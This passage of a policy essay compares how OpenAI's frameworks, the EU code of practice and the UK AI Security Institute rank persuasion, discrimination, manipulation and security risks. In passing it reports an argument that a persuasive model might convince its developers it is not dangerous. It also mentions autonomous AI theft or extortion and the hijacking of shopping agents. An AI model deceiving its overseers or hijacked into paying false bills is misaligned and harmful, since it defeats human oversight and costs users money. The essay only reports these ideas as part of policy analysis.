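Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself met all five criteria. OpenAI said that persuasion did not, without specifying which ones it failed. Another reason it gave was that it already forbade customers to use its products for political manipulation and investigated influence operations. It also thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as common standards for recording where an image came from.

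Persuasion can be measured, which is one of the criteria. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it on nearly 77,000 people, so a developer can test how far a model moves opinion in a conversation. Severity and novelty are harder to establish. The propaganda in Myanmar accompanied killing on a scale far above OpenAI's threshold, but nobody knows how many deaths the posts caused, and the army wrote them without AI. Propaganda also tends to work gradually, so the last criterion is hard to meet.

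Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, suspects that the last criterion was the one that excluded persuasion. He accepts that a company can wait to act if people will be able to repair the harm after it starts. But he argues that persuasion could prevent that repair, because people whom a model has convinced won't want to undo what it did. A sufficiently persuasive model might even convince its developers that it wasn't dangerous. This is a serious argument, but it concerns a much stronger model than any in the experiments, where most of the effect on opinion faded within months.

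Other critics spoke to Fortune for Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Courtney Radsch, a researcher at Brookings and other institutes, said OpenAI had ignored context, and that persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI fakes, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception just as models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it was dangerous to let companies remove a risk from their own rules when their models were getting close to posing it.

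A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, defended the company. He thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through terms of service, because tests before release evaluate manipulation poorly and the risk is vaguer than that of a cyberattack. The later experiment by Velez and colleagues partly supports him. If the amount of propaganda people see matters more than how convincing it is, monitoring accounts should prevent more harm than testing how persuasive a model is. But monitoring works only on models that OpenAI runs itself, and some people will already have seen a campaign by the time it is detected.

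OpenAI's framework gives little support to critics who want more work on payments. Its severity threshold is so high that it also excludes most of the financial harm they worry about. The Arup fraud cost about $25 million, which is 1/8,000 of $200 billion, and all the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 came to less than half a per cent of $200 billion. OpenAI tracks how well its models can attack other people's computers, which could matter greatly to banks, but the framework has no category for how easily a thief can hijack a shopping agent. It ranks catastrophes above everyday harm of both kinds. A footnote says that OpenAI's wider safety work covers many lesser harms, so the company can keep working on a risk after removing it from the framework.

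### How discrimination became optional in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and a group of independent experts drafted a code of practice to explain how. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed six risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

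By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list had shrunk to four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation, now called "harmful manipulation". Discrimination moved to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider, along with threats to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes.

Civil society groups objected that the drafters had their priorities backwards. Discrimination by automated systems was well documented, but nobody had yet lost control of an advanced model in the way the drafters feared. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in protest because it thought the text did too little to protect people's access to reliable information. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament also complained that the draft made it voluntary to test whether a model could spread disinformation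 and undermine democracy.

Their complaint was only partly right, because developers still had to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, meaning whether someone could use their model for a campaign to distort people's behaviour. Checking whether the model gave honest users false information about an election was optional.

The objectors had a good legal argument, because the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and it is odd for a code to make optional something the law mentions. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the most capable models, and a less capable model that sorts job applications can discriminate too. Other parts of the Act deal with that kind of use. The definition could not settle the dispute, because each side relied on a different part of it.

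The final code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. A developer must fully assess the four compulsory risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must also identify other risks that its model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of them are systemic. The code gives examples to consider, including discrimination and "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". If the developer decides that one of these risks is systemic, it must assess and reduce it in the same way.

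Under the code, a company must consider hate speech but may conclude, with reasons, that its model adds no systemic risk there. It cannot conclude this about manipulation or cyberattacks, which are on the code's compulsory list. The code therefore ranks propaganda level with hacking, and hateful content below both. It also requires developers to protect their models from theft, but the compulsory list, which leaves out hate speech, also leaves out tricking a shopping agent into paying a false bill.

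The code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act that it explains are binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

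### Manipulation returns to OpenAI's list

OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, 13 months after it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The new framework describes how the company meets the requirements of the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains in force.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
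|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on the gravest risks | Compliance with Californian and EU rules |
| Harm to people | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | More than 50 deaths |
| Financial harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion from a single incident |
| Main categories | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
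| Persuasion or manipulation | Left to usage rules and investigations | Listed, without developed risk levels |

The thresholds in the new framework are at least 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for financial damage. They resemble those in the Californian law, which defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. That law doesn't list manipulation as a cause of catastrophe, but OpenAI includes it on its own list because the European code requires it.

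These numbers are hard to apply to manipulation. A stolen election has no clear dollar value, and its effects might build up over years instead of arising from a single incident. The false tariff headline of April 2025 moved American share values by trillions of dollars, but only for minutes, so it's unclear whether it would count as a loss of more than $1 billion or as almost no loss. Theft is easier to measure, and OpenAI's description of "loss of control" includes a model that acts on its own in ways that would amount to theft or extortion if a person did them. An autonomous AI that stole $1 billion would therefore qualify, but thousands of small thefts by people who had hijacked shopping agents probably wouldn't.

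The framework sets three levels of danger for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For cyberattacks, the levels run from giving help that anyone could find in public sources to breaking into many well-protected systems without human guidance. The framework also has a heading for harmful manipulation but sets no levels for it. OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the other three risks are, but says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation. It believes that monitoring after release will often protect better than testing beforehand, which is close to what it said when it dropped persuasion.

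This may mean OpenAI does not meet the code's requirements. Developers must define measurable risk levels for each of the four compulsory risks, and may use other criteria only for other risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the area is so new, which is a strange description given that the company published ratings of its models' persuasiveness in 2024.

Other developers have gone further. Anthropic tested one of its models against a threshold for manipulation in September. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework two months after the EU published the final code. It defined the danger as a model that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind presented the addition as a product of its own research, though the code may also have influenced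 it. Two of the largest developers had made opposite decisions about the same risk within six months of each other.

### Whether security gained anything

Britain is the best place to look for an increase in security work. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the institute's new name along with a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the institute was advertising in July 2025 for someone to lead work on criminal misuse. The team is a real addition, and because it covers fraud, it is also relevant to financial harm. But crime was already part of the institute's remit, and the government could have created the team without giving up bias research.

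Much larger sums followed in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an extra £120 million, nearly twice its annual budget, without saying over how many years. A further £70 million will pay for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million will go to cyber defence. Biosecurity received the most, £165 million. Collins (2026), in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, puts the whole package at about £600 million.

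Savings on bias research could not have covered this funding, which came 20 months after the institute was renamed. The government justified it by citing the threat of cyberattacks, biological dangers and other misuse of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Ministers would probably have provided much of the money even if the institute had kept its old name.

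The new name may still have made the institute easier to fund. Albergotti feared that people working to prevent catastrophes would lose political support if they also had to defend controversial rules about content, and an institute that avoids arguments about speech has fewer opponents. This benefit would come from separating the two kinds of work, without stopping either. It remains only a possibility, because there is no otherwise identical country that kept the old name to compare with Britain.

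The critics would be less pleased with how Britain is spending the money, because none of the four security items is specifically for payments or for agents that handle money. Banks may benefit from the search for weaknesses in the economy's software, but so will hospitals and power companies.

OpenAI's record is more ambiguous. It was already tracking cybersecurity in 2023, so it did not add hacking as a replacement for persuasion. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promised more detail on how it would design and check its safeguards. Other changes made the framework less strict. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI had also previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but the revised framework allowed it to release a high-risk model if it considered the safeguards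 sufficient.

OpenAI strengthened its security measures in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Path to Astra* attributes this to the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI would have needed such measures even if it had continued testing for persuasion.

It did not free up the staff who deal with propaganda either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that ended in August, when the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts. Its investigators started with AI-written social media posts and traced them to a supposed research institute in Israel. The institute's website featured copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people, but uncovering it took the kind of skilled work that critics want moved to security.

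In 2025 OpenAI gave up a set of pre-release tests that may have occupied only a few people. Staff counts from before and after would show whether any of them moved to security work. Without such figures, the clearest increases in security work, in Britain and at OpenAI, came after models had become much better at hacking.
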